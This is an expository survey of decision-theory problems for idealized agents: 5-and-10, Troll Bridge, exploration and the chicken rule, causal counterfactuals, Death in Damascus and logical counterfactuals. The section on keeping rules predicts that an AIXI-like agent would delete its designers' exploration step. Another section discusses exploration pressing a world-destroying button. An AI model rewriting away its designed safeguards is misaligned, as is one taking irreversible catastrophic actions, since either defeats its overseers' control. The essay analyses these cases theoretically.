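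Demski objects to letting an agent respect proofs only loosely. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he points out that every other consideration favors tying beliefs more closely to proofs, since an agent that ties them loosely loses money to traders. An agent that improved its beliefs in this way would then make a worse decision at the bridge.

The standard market also allows unlimited bets on the two bills, so once there is a proof of what the $10 bill pays, other traders can outspend the wealthy trader who holds its price near 0. According to *passing troll bridge*, this invalidates an earlier argument that different inductors can settle on different bills, although the post suggests that choosing the order in which proofs appear could still produce either result.

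### Whether the problem is fair

Demski presents the result as a dilemma. An agent without the chicken rule is open to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which he considers much more common. An agent with the rule is open to the proof about the bridge. He concludes that one might need an entirely different way to exclude spurious proofs, or might have to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard. (He later suggested an escape in which an agent's counterfactual expectations don't have to respect proofs.)

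*Musings on Exploration* rejects the problem as unfair, because the troll punishes experimentation itself. No method that relies on randomized trials can do well when those trials always fail. One can also design a troll against almost any learner. If an agent starts with high estimates for untried actions, a troll can punish it for acting on them. If an agent calculates how much it would learn from crossing, a troll can blow up the bridge when that value is high. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll punished anyone thinking of trying something unusual.

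The post initially made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. A commenter replied that this method also randomizes. The author then agreed that a troll could defeat a version of it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the action the agent ranked highest.

This reply is convincing for agents that learn only from experience. Demski himself doesn't count their failures as real cases of Troll Bridge, because the failures depend on the agent's starting estimates. If such an agent starts with a high enough estimate for crossing, it crosses safely on every ordinary round. A stricter troll could punish any crossing that past successes don't justify, but then no agent could ever get across, so failing wouldn't be a sign of a fault in the agent.

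The reply is much weaker for the probabilistic agent with the chicken rule, because the troll punishes only crossings under rule 1, which never triggers. The agent could cross safely the first time without any experiment, yet it refuses to cross, whatever its starting beliefs, as long as they respect proofs. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory still call the problem unfair, because they think the agent can sensibly treat its crossing as settling whether PA is consistent. Demski regards this as the main point in dispute for the proof-based version. The defense doesn't help the probabilistic agent, which could have accepted a small risk.

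### What exploration teaches when others predict the agent

Exploration can also mislead an agent when nobody means to punish it for exploring. Exploration only works if the agent can't foresee it, and a predictor often can't foresee it either. The agent then learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what would happen if it took that action reliably.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day, and the predictor knows the agent's usual choice but not when it will explore.

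| Usual choice | Opaque box | Payoff on ordinary days | Payoff when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (both boxes) |
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $0 (one box) |

In both rows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. An agent that usually takes one box therefore learns from exploration to take both, and the predictor soon starts leaving the opaque box empty. An agent that usually takes both learns to keep doing so. The data are accurate, but they never include what the agent would earn by becoming a reliable one-boxer. An agent like Slepnev's, which uses only the chicken rule for proofs, would take one box if the predictor ran a copy of its program.

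*Predictable Exploration* considers letting others foresee the agent's exploration. This would help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would fill the opaque box on days when the agent was about to try taking only that box. But if the agent itself can foresee its exploration, its conditional estimates become unreliable again. Predictable exploration also causes problems in the prisoner's dilemma, where a partner who knows that the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent would wrongly learn that cooperation leads to poor outcomes.

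Demski proposes exploring policies instead of single actions in the prisoner's dilemma. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. Under the payoffs used earlier, a partner gets about $1 by always defecting against NicerBot and $3 by always cooperating. Two NicerBots raise each other's probabilities until both cooperate. The policy works only if the partner considers how NicerBot will respond. According to Demski, the usual agents built on logical inductors defect against it, and a shrewd partner might hold out for a more generous policy.

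### Choosing a policy early

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent loses money by thinking too much. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out what the opaque box contains before it chooses. Once the agent knows the contents, it takes both boxes, because doing so brings an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor can foresee this without simulating all of the agent's reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that took only the opaque box without thinking would have received $1,000,000.

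*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) repairs this by dividing the decision into two stages. The agent first runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes later beliefs as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for the full time and takes the action the policy returns. The agent explores among policies at the first stage. It can't predict this exploration from its early beliefs, but anyone with more computing time can. The estimates it uses are therefore well defined and reflect what happens when others know what the agent will do.

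If the predictor has enough time to repeat the first stage, it knows the agent's policy. The agent's early beliefs don't yet reveal what is in the box, so it can see that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box, and it chooses that policy. The agent can even exploit a lenient predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, a policy that takes one box with 96% probability still gets the million, plus an extra $1,000 4% of the time, for an average of $1,000,040.

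The drawback is that the agent relies on beliefs it formed when it knew less. If the first stage lasted for the square root of the total time, beliefs from day 100 would determine the policy for day 10,000. If the first stage ends earlier, more predictors can predict the agent, but its beliefs may be wildly inaccurate, and it takes longer to learn which policies are good. If the first stage ends too late, the agent already knows the information it needed to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principle for choosing when to end the first stage.

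He illustrates the risk of deciding too late with an agent whose creator runs its program only after predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it has any evidence that it exists, it decides to plant. If it has already learned from its axioms or senses that it exists, planting looks like a pure loss. The creator would never have run an agent that reasons this way.

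A comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof-based agent probably can't use the same repair when the predictor reasons in a stronger formal system. The agent would have to commit early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have verified that the predictor's results are sound. Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. A logical inductor doesn't need to verify this, because it can learn from experience to trust the stronger system.

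However, policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge. Demski sketches a proof that crossing under any policy, except to explore, eventually looks bad to the agent, even if it starts with favorable beliefs. Shortening the first stage only delays this if the stage keeps getting longer over the series of rounds, because it eventually becomes long enough for the agent to find the proof.

### Actions that can't be undone

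When an agent explores by taking the $5, it loses $5 and can take the $10 next time. *Musings on Exploration* gives three examples of actions that leave no next time: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. In Demski's example, an agent that has to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

Any schedule of blind exploration that avoids this also gives up the guarantee of learning. Suppose the agent tries each action, including the button, independently with a given probability each day. The table shows the results after 1,000 days, with the average number of trials given for a harmless action.

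| Daily probability of trying each action | Average number of trials | Chance that the button is still unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1/(n + 1) on day n | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| 1/2ⁿ on day n | 1 | 29% |

With the first two schedules, the chance that the button remains unpressed falls toward zero. With the third, the button may stay unpressed forever, but the agent may also stop exploring too soon to learn anything.

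The chicken rule avoids this problem as long as the formal system is sound, because the rule never triggers. In an unsound system, a false proof that the agent won't press the button would make the agent press it. If the system is inconsistent, it proves that the agent won't take any of its actions, and the agent takes whichever action it checks first, so it would be sensible to have it check a harmless action first.

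Demski would have the agent explore only when the information seems worth the risk, rather than force it to explore. He would settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a proof that the agent explores everything except what it considers too dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that smaller tests can often identify a trap, as with small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas. It would also have an inexperienced agent let a human choose whenever the agent suspected that an action was irreversible. These measures reduce the danger, but an agent that avoids an action out of a false fear may never discover that the fear is false, as with AIXI's belief in hell.

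A commenter argued that whether an action counts as a trap depends partly on how one describes one's uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, and another gives even odds. If these are real chances, the first action is the better gamble. But if the uncertainty is about which of several deterministic worlds the agent is in, the same action is a trap in some of those worlds, and no method can guarantee a good result in all of them. The commenter concluded that designers can only aim for an agent that does the best it can given reasonable beliefs.

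### Whether an agent would keep the rules

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a version of AIXI with added exploration would delete its exploration step. When the agent explores, it takes an action that it may consider worse than another, so by its current beliefs the same program without exploration has a higher expected utility.

A commenter replied that an agent could keep the exploration step if it recognized that exploring was useful, but the agent may be unable to recognize this. Suppose it takes each bill at least 1% of the time. If it correctly values the $10 bill, taking the $5 bill in 1% of rounds costs it an average of five cents a round. If it wrongly thinks the $10 bill is worthless, taking that bill in 1% of rounds also seems to cost five cents a round. The apparent cost is therefore the same whether or not the agent still needs to explore. If it deletes the step while it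 holds the false belief, it takes the $5 bill forever. It would keep the step only if it cared about later rounds and suspected that its estimates might be wrong.

The case for keeping the chicken rule is stronger, since the rule has no downside in a sound system and the agent can see why it needs it. The commenter compared keeping the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor provides the million only if the agent would take one box after seeing it. Once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes looks better, but an agent that would take both never sees it. Similarly, an agent that had already proved that it won't take the $10 would see no reason to defy the proof, since it could also prove that the $10 was worthless. The rule protects the agent only if the agent is committed in advance to defying such a proof.

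An agent that chose its policy early would have less reason to rewrite it. Demski thinks a policy probably wouldn't gain by replacing itself with another that runs equally fast, because it could look up what the inductor expects the other policy to do and do the same. But this stability comes from fixing the policy at the start, and he would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. The commenter also thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could start with the chicken rule and later set it aside for problems like Troll Bridge. The agent would have to decide this by sensible reasoning, which would itself rely on the chicken rule.

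## Causal and other counterfactuals that do not condition on the action

An agent that evaluates its actions by conditioning on them must give every action a nonzero probability, since it would otherwise divide by zero. Causal decision theory never divides by the probability of an action. This suggests that an agent needs to be uncertain of its own choice only if it evaluates actions by conditioning. If so, the chicken rule and exploration are patches for a method that it would be better to replace.

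### A value that ignores the action's probability

Causal theory starts from hypotheses about what depends on what. David Lewis called them dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present actions, according to the definition that *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* takes from him. Joyce writes the value of an action A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K),

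where the sum runs over all the hypotheses K, P(K) is the agent's probability for K, and u(A, K) is the utility of taking A if K is true.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that both bills are genuine and thinks there is a 10% chance that the $10 bill is a worthless forgery. The $5 bill is worth $5 under both hypotheses. The expected value of the $10 bill is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9. This calculation doesn't use the probability of taking the $10 bill, so the value is still $9 if the agent is certain that it will take the $5. If the agent is also certain that both bills are genuine, the value is $10, whereas conditioning on taking the $10 bill would give 0/0.

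*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* mentions, as a second advantage, that a causal agent can avoid the endless loop of simulating itself. In a causal counterfactual, the agent's program still runs, but an outside intervention sets the action, overriding the program's output. The model can therefore ignore the program, at least when nobody else is predicting the agent.

Plommer (2015) points out in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the causal and evidential values of an action are the same if the agent is sure to take it. Both values depend only on how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. So once the agent is certain of its choice, causal and evidential decision theory can differ only about the actions it won't take.

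Some versions of the causal formula still require the division. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* compares the versions that the theory's founders proposed. The simplest weights each outcome by the probability that it would result if the agent took the action. This fails when the result is a matter of chance. Suppose a bet on a coin costs $100 and pays $1 for heads. If it is false that the coin would land heads and also false that it would land tails, both outcomes get probability 0. The bet then has a value of 0 and looks no worse than declining it.

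Lewis handled chance by having each hypothesis K assign a probability to every outcome under each action. But he defined the utility of taking A under K as an expectation conditional on both A and K. If A has probability 0, so does "A and K", and the sum again contains a division by zero. The agent can avoid this by calculating the expectation directly from the probabilities K assigns. If K gives the $10 bill a 90% chance of being worth its face value, the bill is worth $9 under K, whatever the agent expects to do.

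### Imaging

Another way to write the causal formula uses imaging. To condition on an action, an agent discards every possible world in which it doesn't take the action and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves each world's probability to the closest world, or worlds, in which the agent takes the action.

The agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives probability 0.9 to a world where it takes the $5 and both bills are genuine, and 0.1 to one where it takes the $5 and the $10 bill is forged. If it conditions on taking the $10, it discards both worlds and has no probability left to scale up. If it images on taking the $10, it moves 0.9 to a world where it takes a genuine $10 bill and 0.1 to one where it takes a forged one, so the value of taking the $10 is again $9. *Letters from Long Ago* similarly describes an option's value as the sum of its utilities at different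 possible worlds, weighted by the agent's probabilities for those worlds.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* explains the difference with a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Suppose 10% of people are rich, and that half of the rich and 1% of everyone else own a Rolex. Conditional on owning one, the chance of being rich is about 85%. Imaging leaves that chance at no more than 10%, since buying a Rolex doesn't make anyone rich.

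Imaging also removes the problem with Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic rays. Conditioning on the best action implies that their agent has been damaged. Imaging on that action moves probability from worlds where the agent is undamaged to worlds where it is undamaged and takes the best action, provided that these count as closer than worlds in which cosmic rays have struck.

The $10 value depends on this proviso. In Gallow's general definition, an imaging rule takes a world and an action and returns a probability distribution in which the action happens. A rule that moved all the probability to worlds where the $10 bill pays nothing would also fit this definition, and it would give the bill a definite value of $0. Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". To get $10, one has to add that a bill's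 worth does not depend on who takes it. Fusco's corresponding constraint is that if the agent is certain that some fact is causally independent of its action, imaging on the action leaves the probability of that fact unchanged.

### Interventions on a deterministic agent

A deterministic agent's program and circumstances, together with the laws of physics, determine what it will do. If it takes the $10, a world with the same past in which it takes the $5 must violate a physical law somewhere. Taylor objects that this violation could have important consequences besides changing the action.

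The usual reply, also due to Lewis, is that the break can be small. As Kment summarizes it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the closest world in which the agent acts differently matches the real one until shortly before the action, then departs from it through a tiny "miracle" and obeys the laws from then on. In the 5-and-10 problem, the miracle might be a stray current in one transistor. The current doesn't change what either bill is worth, so the formula still gives the right answer.

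But someone has to decide which physical events make up the action, and this decision can affect the result. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Suppose the agent could take the $10 only after a long calculation that would ruin its hardware. An intervention that sets the output to "take the $10" skips the calculation and its heat, so the causal value of taking the $10 leaves out the damage.

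The problem is harder when the payoff depends on the facts that determine the action. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a choice in which causal decision theory recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one it is certain to win. Kment, who credits such cases to Arif Ahmed, gives a version in which the agent either raises its arm or keeps it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that the agent keeps its arm down.

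| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises its arm** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Keeps its arm down** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The agent is certain that determinism is true. If it raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, P is true and it wins $1, so it should obviously keep its arm down. But P concerns only the past and the laws, which the agent can't affect, so the causal formula uses the same probability r for P when evaluating both actions. By that formula, raising the arm is worth 10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10 dollars, so raising it is $9 better whatever r is.

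Suppose the agent is certain that it will keep its arm down. Then r is 1, and it values raising its arm at $10. This value is well defined, but an agent that raises its arm loses $1 in every world that obeys the laws. If the agent follows the formula and becomes certain that it will raise its arm, r falls to 0. It then expects to lose $1 and thinks that it would have lost $10 by keeping its arm down, so it doesn't change its mind again. Like the agent that always takes the $5, it settles on the worse action because of a false estimate of the better one. Exploration wouldn't necessarily help, because whenever the agent kept its arm down and won $1, it could conclude that P was true that time.

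One could instead keep the laws intact and suppose a slightly different past. Kment grants that this gives the right answer here, but describes a similar bet where it fails. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson would have the agent ignore an outcome if it is certain that the outcome would require a broken law. Raising the arm can then only lose $1, and keeping it down can only win $1. Joyce, by contrast, defends the causal verdict in a variant where the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. He argues that if determinism is true, the agent has no real choice, so it should evaluate its options assuming determinism is false.

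Kment proposes evaluating each action on the assumption that it is compatible with everything the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. For an agent that is certain its choice isn't predetermined, the assumption adds nothing, and Kment's rule agrees with causal theory. For an agent that is certain its choice is predetermined, an action is compatible with the past and the laws only if the agent takes it, so assuming compatibility amounts to conditioning on the action, and the rule agrees with evidential theory. If a deterministic program knows what it is and is certain that it will take the $5, the value of the $10 is therefore 0/0 again. Although the rule was meant to handle deterministic agents, an agent that knows it is deterministic must still be uncertain of its choice to use it.

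These bets are contrived, but copies and predictors create the same difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Intervening on one agent's choice doesn't change the other's. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. An agent certain that both would cooperate would value defecting at 3, even though it could never get that payoff, because two copies of the same program can't make different choices.

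Many philosophers accept the recommendation to defect, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. They would say that the value of 3 correctly describes what defecting would bring. The dispute is about which facts to hold fixed when an agent imagines acting differently, and the formula can't settle it because those facts are an input to the formula.

### Learning what depends on what

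The calculation for the two bills assumed that the agent already had sensible probabilities for the hypotheses K. An agent that has to learn them gets no direct evidence about the actions it doesn't take. An action that nobody performs has no consequences, as Hájek notes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. (He is making a point about the meaning of "consequences", but it also means that there is nothing to observe.)

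Suppose the $10 bill is genuine, but the agent gives this a probability of only 0.4. It values the bill at $4, so it takes the $5 instead. It would receive $5 whether or not the bill was genuine, so the payment isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 0.4. After a thousand rounds, the agent still values the $10 bill at $4. Making it less certain of its choice wouldn't change this, because the formula gives $4 whether the agent thinks it has a 0%, 30% or 90% chance of taking the bill.

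A single trial would reveal whether the bill is genuine. Like the gambler with the slot machines, an agent that plans ahead will run the trial if enough rounds remain, and it can be certain beforehand that it will. A causal agent therefore still needs experience, but it can get it while certain of its own choice.

Taylor's list of earlier solutions to the 5-and-10 problem supports this, since it puts both causal and evidential decision theories based on logical inductors under exploration. Such an agent can't learn what an untried action would bring just by not conditioning on the action.

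The objection is weaker when the agent has other sources of evidence, because it needs to try an action only when nothing else would distinguish the hypotheses. The agent could check the watermark on the $10 bill, read the program that pays out, or watch somebody else spend a similar bill. In the original 5-and-10 problem, the agent has the source code of the universe, so it needs no trials.

Trials can also mislead a causal agent, for example if it has taken the $10 only on days when its hardware was faulty. Random exploration prevents this by making the choice independent of the fault, as in a randomized trial.

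### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the probabilities of the hypotheses depend on what the agent expects to do, unlike in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in one of the two cities. In Fusco's retelling, Death works from an appointment book that he wrote weeks in advance, and the agent can't change it. But Death is an excellent predictor, so wherever the agent goes, it should expect to find that the book named that city.

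Let p be the agent's probability that it will go to Aleppo, and assume Death predicts perfectly. Then the probability that Death is in Aleppo is also p. Going to Damascus saves the agent with probability p, and going to Aleppo saves it with probability 1 − p.

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Chance that Damascus saves the agent | Chance that Aleppo saves the agent | Causal recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
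| 0 | 0 | 1 | Aleppo |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Damascus |

Every entry is defined, including those for an agent that is certain of its choice. But in Death in Damascus, that certainty is unstable. An agent that is sure it will go to Damascus concludes that it should go to Aleppo, and once it is sure it will go to Aleppo, it concludes that it should go to Damascus. With the two bills, taking the $10 is worth more for every p, so an agent that knows it will take the $10 has no reason to reconsider.

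An agent could stop after one calculation. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* considers an agent that would normally have had only a 0.01% chance of traveling to Aleppo. On hearing from Death, it calculates that Damascus is 99.99% likely to be fatal and flees to Aleppo. The article objects that this calculation is false, because the agent uses a 0.01% chance of going to Aleppo to justify going there. An evidential agent avoids the cycle by regarding itself as doomed in both cities, and according to the article it picks the one where it would spend its last days more comfortably.

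Plommer gives a version with money. A contestant may open box A or box B, and gets an extra $10 for opening A. The host has put $100 in whichever box he predicted the contestant wouldn't open. If q is the probability that the money is in A, opening A is worth 100q + 10 dollars and opening B is worth 100(1 − q), so A is better when q is above 0.45. A contestant who has seen the money in A on half of all earlier shows starts with q at 0.5, values A at $60 and B at $50, and decides on A. She then expects the money to be in B, which makes A worth about $10 and B about $100, so she wants to switch. Once she decides on B, she expects the money to be in A and wants to switch back.

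Joyce accepts the formula as a way to evaluate actions at a given moment, but denies that an agent should always act on the result at once. The agent should first consider all its evidence about what its actions would cause, including the evidence its own evaluations provide about what it is likely to choose. In his main example, which he takes from Andy Egan, the agent can shoot at King Alfred. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and they are much more likely to shoot. If the agent thinks it has a 30% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth −5.

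On Joyce's account, the agent should keep revising its beliefs until its evaluations give it no further reason to change them. At that point it gives itself a 50% chance of having the lesion, so shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Its probability of shooting ends up at 60% if it holds fixed how common the lesion is among those who shoot and those who don't, and at 40% if it holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. In both cases, Joyce allows it to shoot or not. The agent ends up uncertain of its own choice only because no certainty would be stable, and it needs no rule to keep it uncertain. In the 5-and-10 problem, the same process ends with the agent certain that it will take the $10.

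Choosing at random doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Plommer compares it to a bet on whether a pet called Tim is a cat or a dog. The two are equally likely, so betting $100 on either is fair. But suppose you must bet on "dog" if Tim's brother Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. The brothers are the same species, so you always lose. Averaging the values of the two bets gives 0, which is wrong because the rule for choosing the bet is correlated with the result. Similarly, a contestant whose q is 0.45 values each box at $55 and might expect $55 from picking one at random. But if the host can foresee her pick, she gets $10 or nothing.

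Fusco uses this dependence on act probabilities to defend causal theory against a dilemma posed by Adam Elga. Suppose an agent is highly confident of a deterministic theory. It seems that the agent should bet on the theory at even odds, and causal theory says that the agent should take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose predictions come from that theory. Elga proves that no method of supposing an action can justify both choices from the same starting beliefs if the method always gives probability 0 to whatever the deterministic theory rules out. Fusco replies that the starting beliefs need not be the same, because the two problems offer different prizes. Learning about the prizes can change what the agent expects to do, and therefore the probabilities of the relevant facts about the past.

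Causal theory therefore doesn't require an agent to be uncertain of its choice, but in these problems it does require the agent to have a probability for it. If, as Levi and Spohn hold, an agent could not assign probabilities to its own options while deliberating, p would not exist, and neither would the probability that Death is in Aleppo.

### Conditional beliefs about actions of probability 0

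An agent could also keep conditioning but give up the ratio rule, as Karl Popper and others did by taking conditional probabilities as basic. Functions of this kind are now called Popper functions. A Popper function can give a value to P(Y | X) even if X has probability 0. For any X that the agent can coherently suppose, the values conditional on X form an ordinary probability distribution in which X has probability 1. They also have to obey the rule

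P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

which continues to hold when every term is conditional on some further assumption.

Suppose the agent is certain that it won't take the $10. Let X be "I take the $10" and Y be "I receive $10". P(X) and P(X and Y) are both 0, so the rule P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) becomes 0 = 0 × P(Y | X). Any number from 0 to 1 satisfies it, so the agent can coherently believe that if it took the bill, it would certainly receive $10, or that it would certainly receive nothing.

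Such beliefs might come from lexicographic probabilities. The agent has an ordered list of probability distributions. It uses the first for most purposes, but when it conditions on an action, it uses the earliest one that gives the action a positive probability. The table compares two agents whose first distributions both give probability 1 to taking the $5.

| | First distribution | Second distribution | Value of the $10 bill | What the agent then does |
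|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | takes the $5, receives $5 | takes the $10, receives $10 | $10 | takes the $10 |
| **Agent 2** | takes the $5, receives $5 | takes the $10, receives nothing | $0 | takes the $5 |

Both lists are coherent. Agent 2 predicts its own choice correctly but is wrong about the $10 bill. Agent 1 is right about the bill, but acting on this belief makes its first distribution false, so it has to change its prediction of itself. Requiring agents to predict themselves accurately would therefore rule out Agent 1's list but not Agent 2's.

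Agent 2 may even be certain of the sentence "if I take the $10, I receive $10". Read as a material implication, the sentence has probability 1 in the first distribution, because the agent never takes the bill there, and probability 0 in the second. To value the bill correctly, the agent has to remain certain of the payout rule when it supposes that it takes the $10. The rule must therefore also hold in the second distribution, but coherence doesn't require that.

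A causal agent meets the extra requirement by using the same probabilities for the hypotheses K whichever action it evaluates. Taylor's conditional oracles meet it by taking the value from nearby states in which the agent sometimes takes the $10. One could also write the payout rule into every distribution on the list by hand, which would be enough for the choice between the two bills. It is less clear what to write for an agent that knows the laws of nature, the past and, as a result, its own choice. To suppose that it acts differently, such an agent has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and it can do so coherently in more than one way.

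## The search for logical counterfactuals

An agent that knows its own program can't suppose that it takes the other bill without giving up something it knows. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a program with a fixed output had given a different output, and a theory of such claims would tell the agent which beliefs to give up. The agent could then be certain that it will take the $5 and still work out that the $10 bill pays $10, so it would need neither the chicken rule nor exploration to compare the two. (It might still have to run trials if it didn't know how the universe pays out.)

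Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break by giving a different output, and how this would affect other algorithms. They aren't sure the question is meaningful. On the standard philosophical view, every counterfactual with an impossible premise is true, so the question has only a trivial answer.

In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) rejects the standard view with an example from the theory of computation. No program can decide whether any formula of logic is valid, and none can decide whether any program halts. Yet it is true that if the first problem were solvable, the second would be too, because questions about halting can be rewritten as questions about validity. It is false that a program could then decide every truth of arithmetic, which is a harder problem. So some impossible suppositions have definite consequences, but the example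 doesn't give an agent a method for finding them.

*Functional decision theory*, a descendant of UDT, depends on such a method. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the theory, concedes that a full specification needs nontrivial logical counterfactuals. A proposal for these has to pass three tests. It should give the $10 bill a value even when the agent is certain not to take it, the value should be right, and the proposal should not reintroduce the agent's uncertainty about itself in another form.

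### Replacing the agent with another program

The simplest proposal is to replace the agent with another program in the description of the universe. To value the $10 bill, the agent calculates what a program that always takes the $10 would receive. The answer is $10 even if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, because the calculation is about a program that does take the $10. The agent doesn't suppose anything impossible, and its beliefs about its own choice don't affect the result. This always gives the right value in Benson-Tilsen's universes, where the payoff depends only on the action.

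The method fails when something else in the universe duplicates the agent's reasoning. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a translation of the agent's program into another programming language. The agent replaces its own program but doesn't recognize the translation, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better. The translation reaches the same conclusion, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

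Finding every copy of the agent would help, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it wouldn't be enough. They consider a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. An agent that misses the connection will defect. Other programs may be connected to the agent without copying it or mentioning it, for example by checking the same mathematical facts before acting. A commenter under *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* argues that this is why replacing every instance of the agent's source code can't be a complete solution.

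### Preferring short proofs

Proofs can reveal connections that a text search would miss. Once PA proves that the agent won't take the $10 bill, it also proves every possible payoff for taking it, but these proofs differ in length. A proof of the correct payoff only needs the payout given in the universe's program, while a spurious proof usually also has to establish what the agent does. Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that Q is what would happen if P were true whenever "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q". The conjecture was deliberately informal because nobody had an independent definition of a correct counterfactual.

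Slepnev's universe with the long computation already gives reason for doubt, because the spurious proof can be the shorter one there. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows the problem more clearly. Suppose the $5 bill pays $5, and the $10 bill pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the $10 if PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", and otherwise takes the $5. The following argument then works in PA.

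1. Suppose the agent takes the $10 bill and the bill pays something. Then PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes this bill only if PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", so PA proves that sentence.
3. PA can verify that the agent's search succeeds, so it also proves A() = 10, and therefore U() = 10.
4. The bill pays $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This contradicts line 1.

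PA therefore proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". It does not prove that the agent would get anything by taking the $10 bill, because in some models of PA the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true, and the agent takes the bill and gets nothing. So the conjecture implies that the agent would get nothing if it took the bill, and also that taking it would make PA inconsistent. But PA is consistent, so intuitively the agent would get $10.

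The failure occurs even when an opposing proof exists. If the agent searches only for proofs of up to n steps, PA can prove both that taking the bill would pay nothing and that it would pay $10. The length of the proof that it would pay nothing grows only with the logarithm of n, but the proof that it would pay $10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken the bill.

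Eisenstat blames line 2, which reasons backward from the agent's action to the proof search that caused it. The reasoning is logically valid, but a causal counterfactual cuts the link between an action and its causes. He concludes that researchers don't yet have a good way to do the same in logic.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by adding the facts that should stay fixed as axioms. For Eisenstat's problem, these are "PA is consistent" and "A() = 10". The enlarged system is inconsistent, so it proves everything, but some proofs are still longer than others. If d(Q) is the length of the shortest proof of Q, the post scores Q by

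v(Q) = d(not Q) / (d(not Q) + d(Q)).

For example, if proving Q takes 50 steps and disproving it takes 4,950, Q scores 0.99. In Eisenstat's problem, "U() = 10" now has a short proof from the program and the new axioms, while proving "U() = 0" requires proving Gödel's theorem. The correct payoff therefore gets the high score.

Eisenstat found another counterexample, to a version with the stronger axiom that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a statement of arithmetic that has no short proof or disproof. The $10 bill pays $10 if X is true and nothing if X is false, and the agent takes it only if it finds a short proof that the bill would pay $10. There is no such proof, so the agent takes the $5. If we add the axiom that the agent takes the $10 bill, it follows that the agent found a proof, that the proof is correct, and that the bill pays $10. This argument is only a few lines long and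 works equally well if X is false. According to a note on the post, the revived conjecture fails too.

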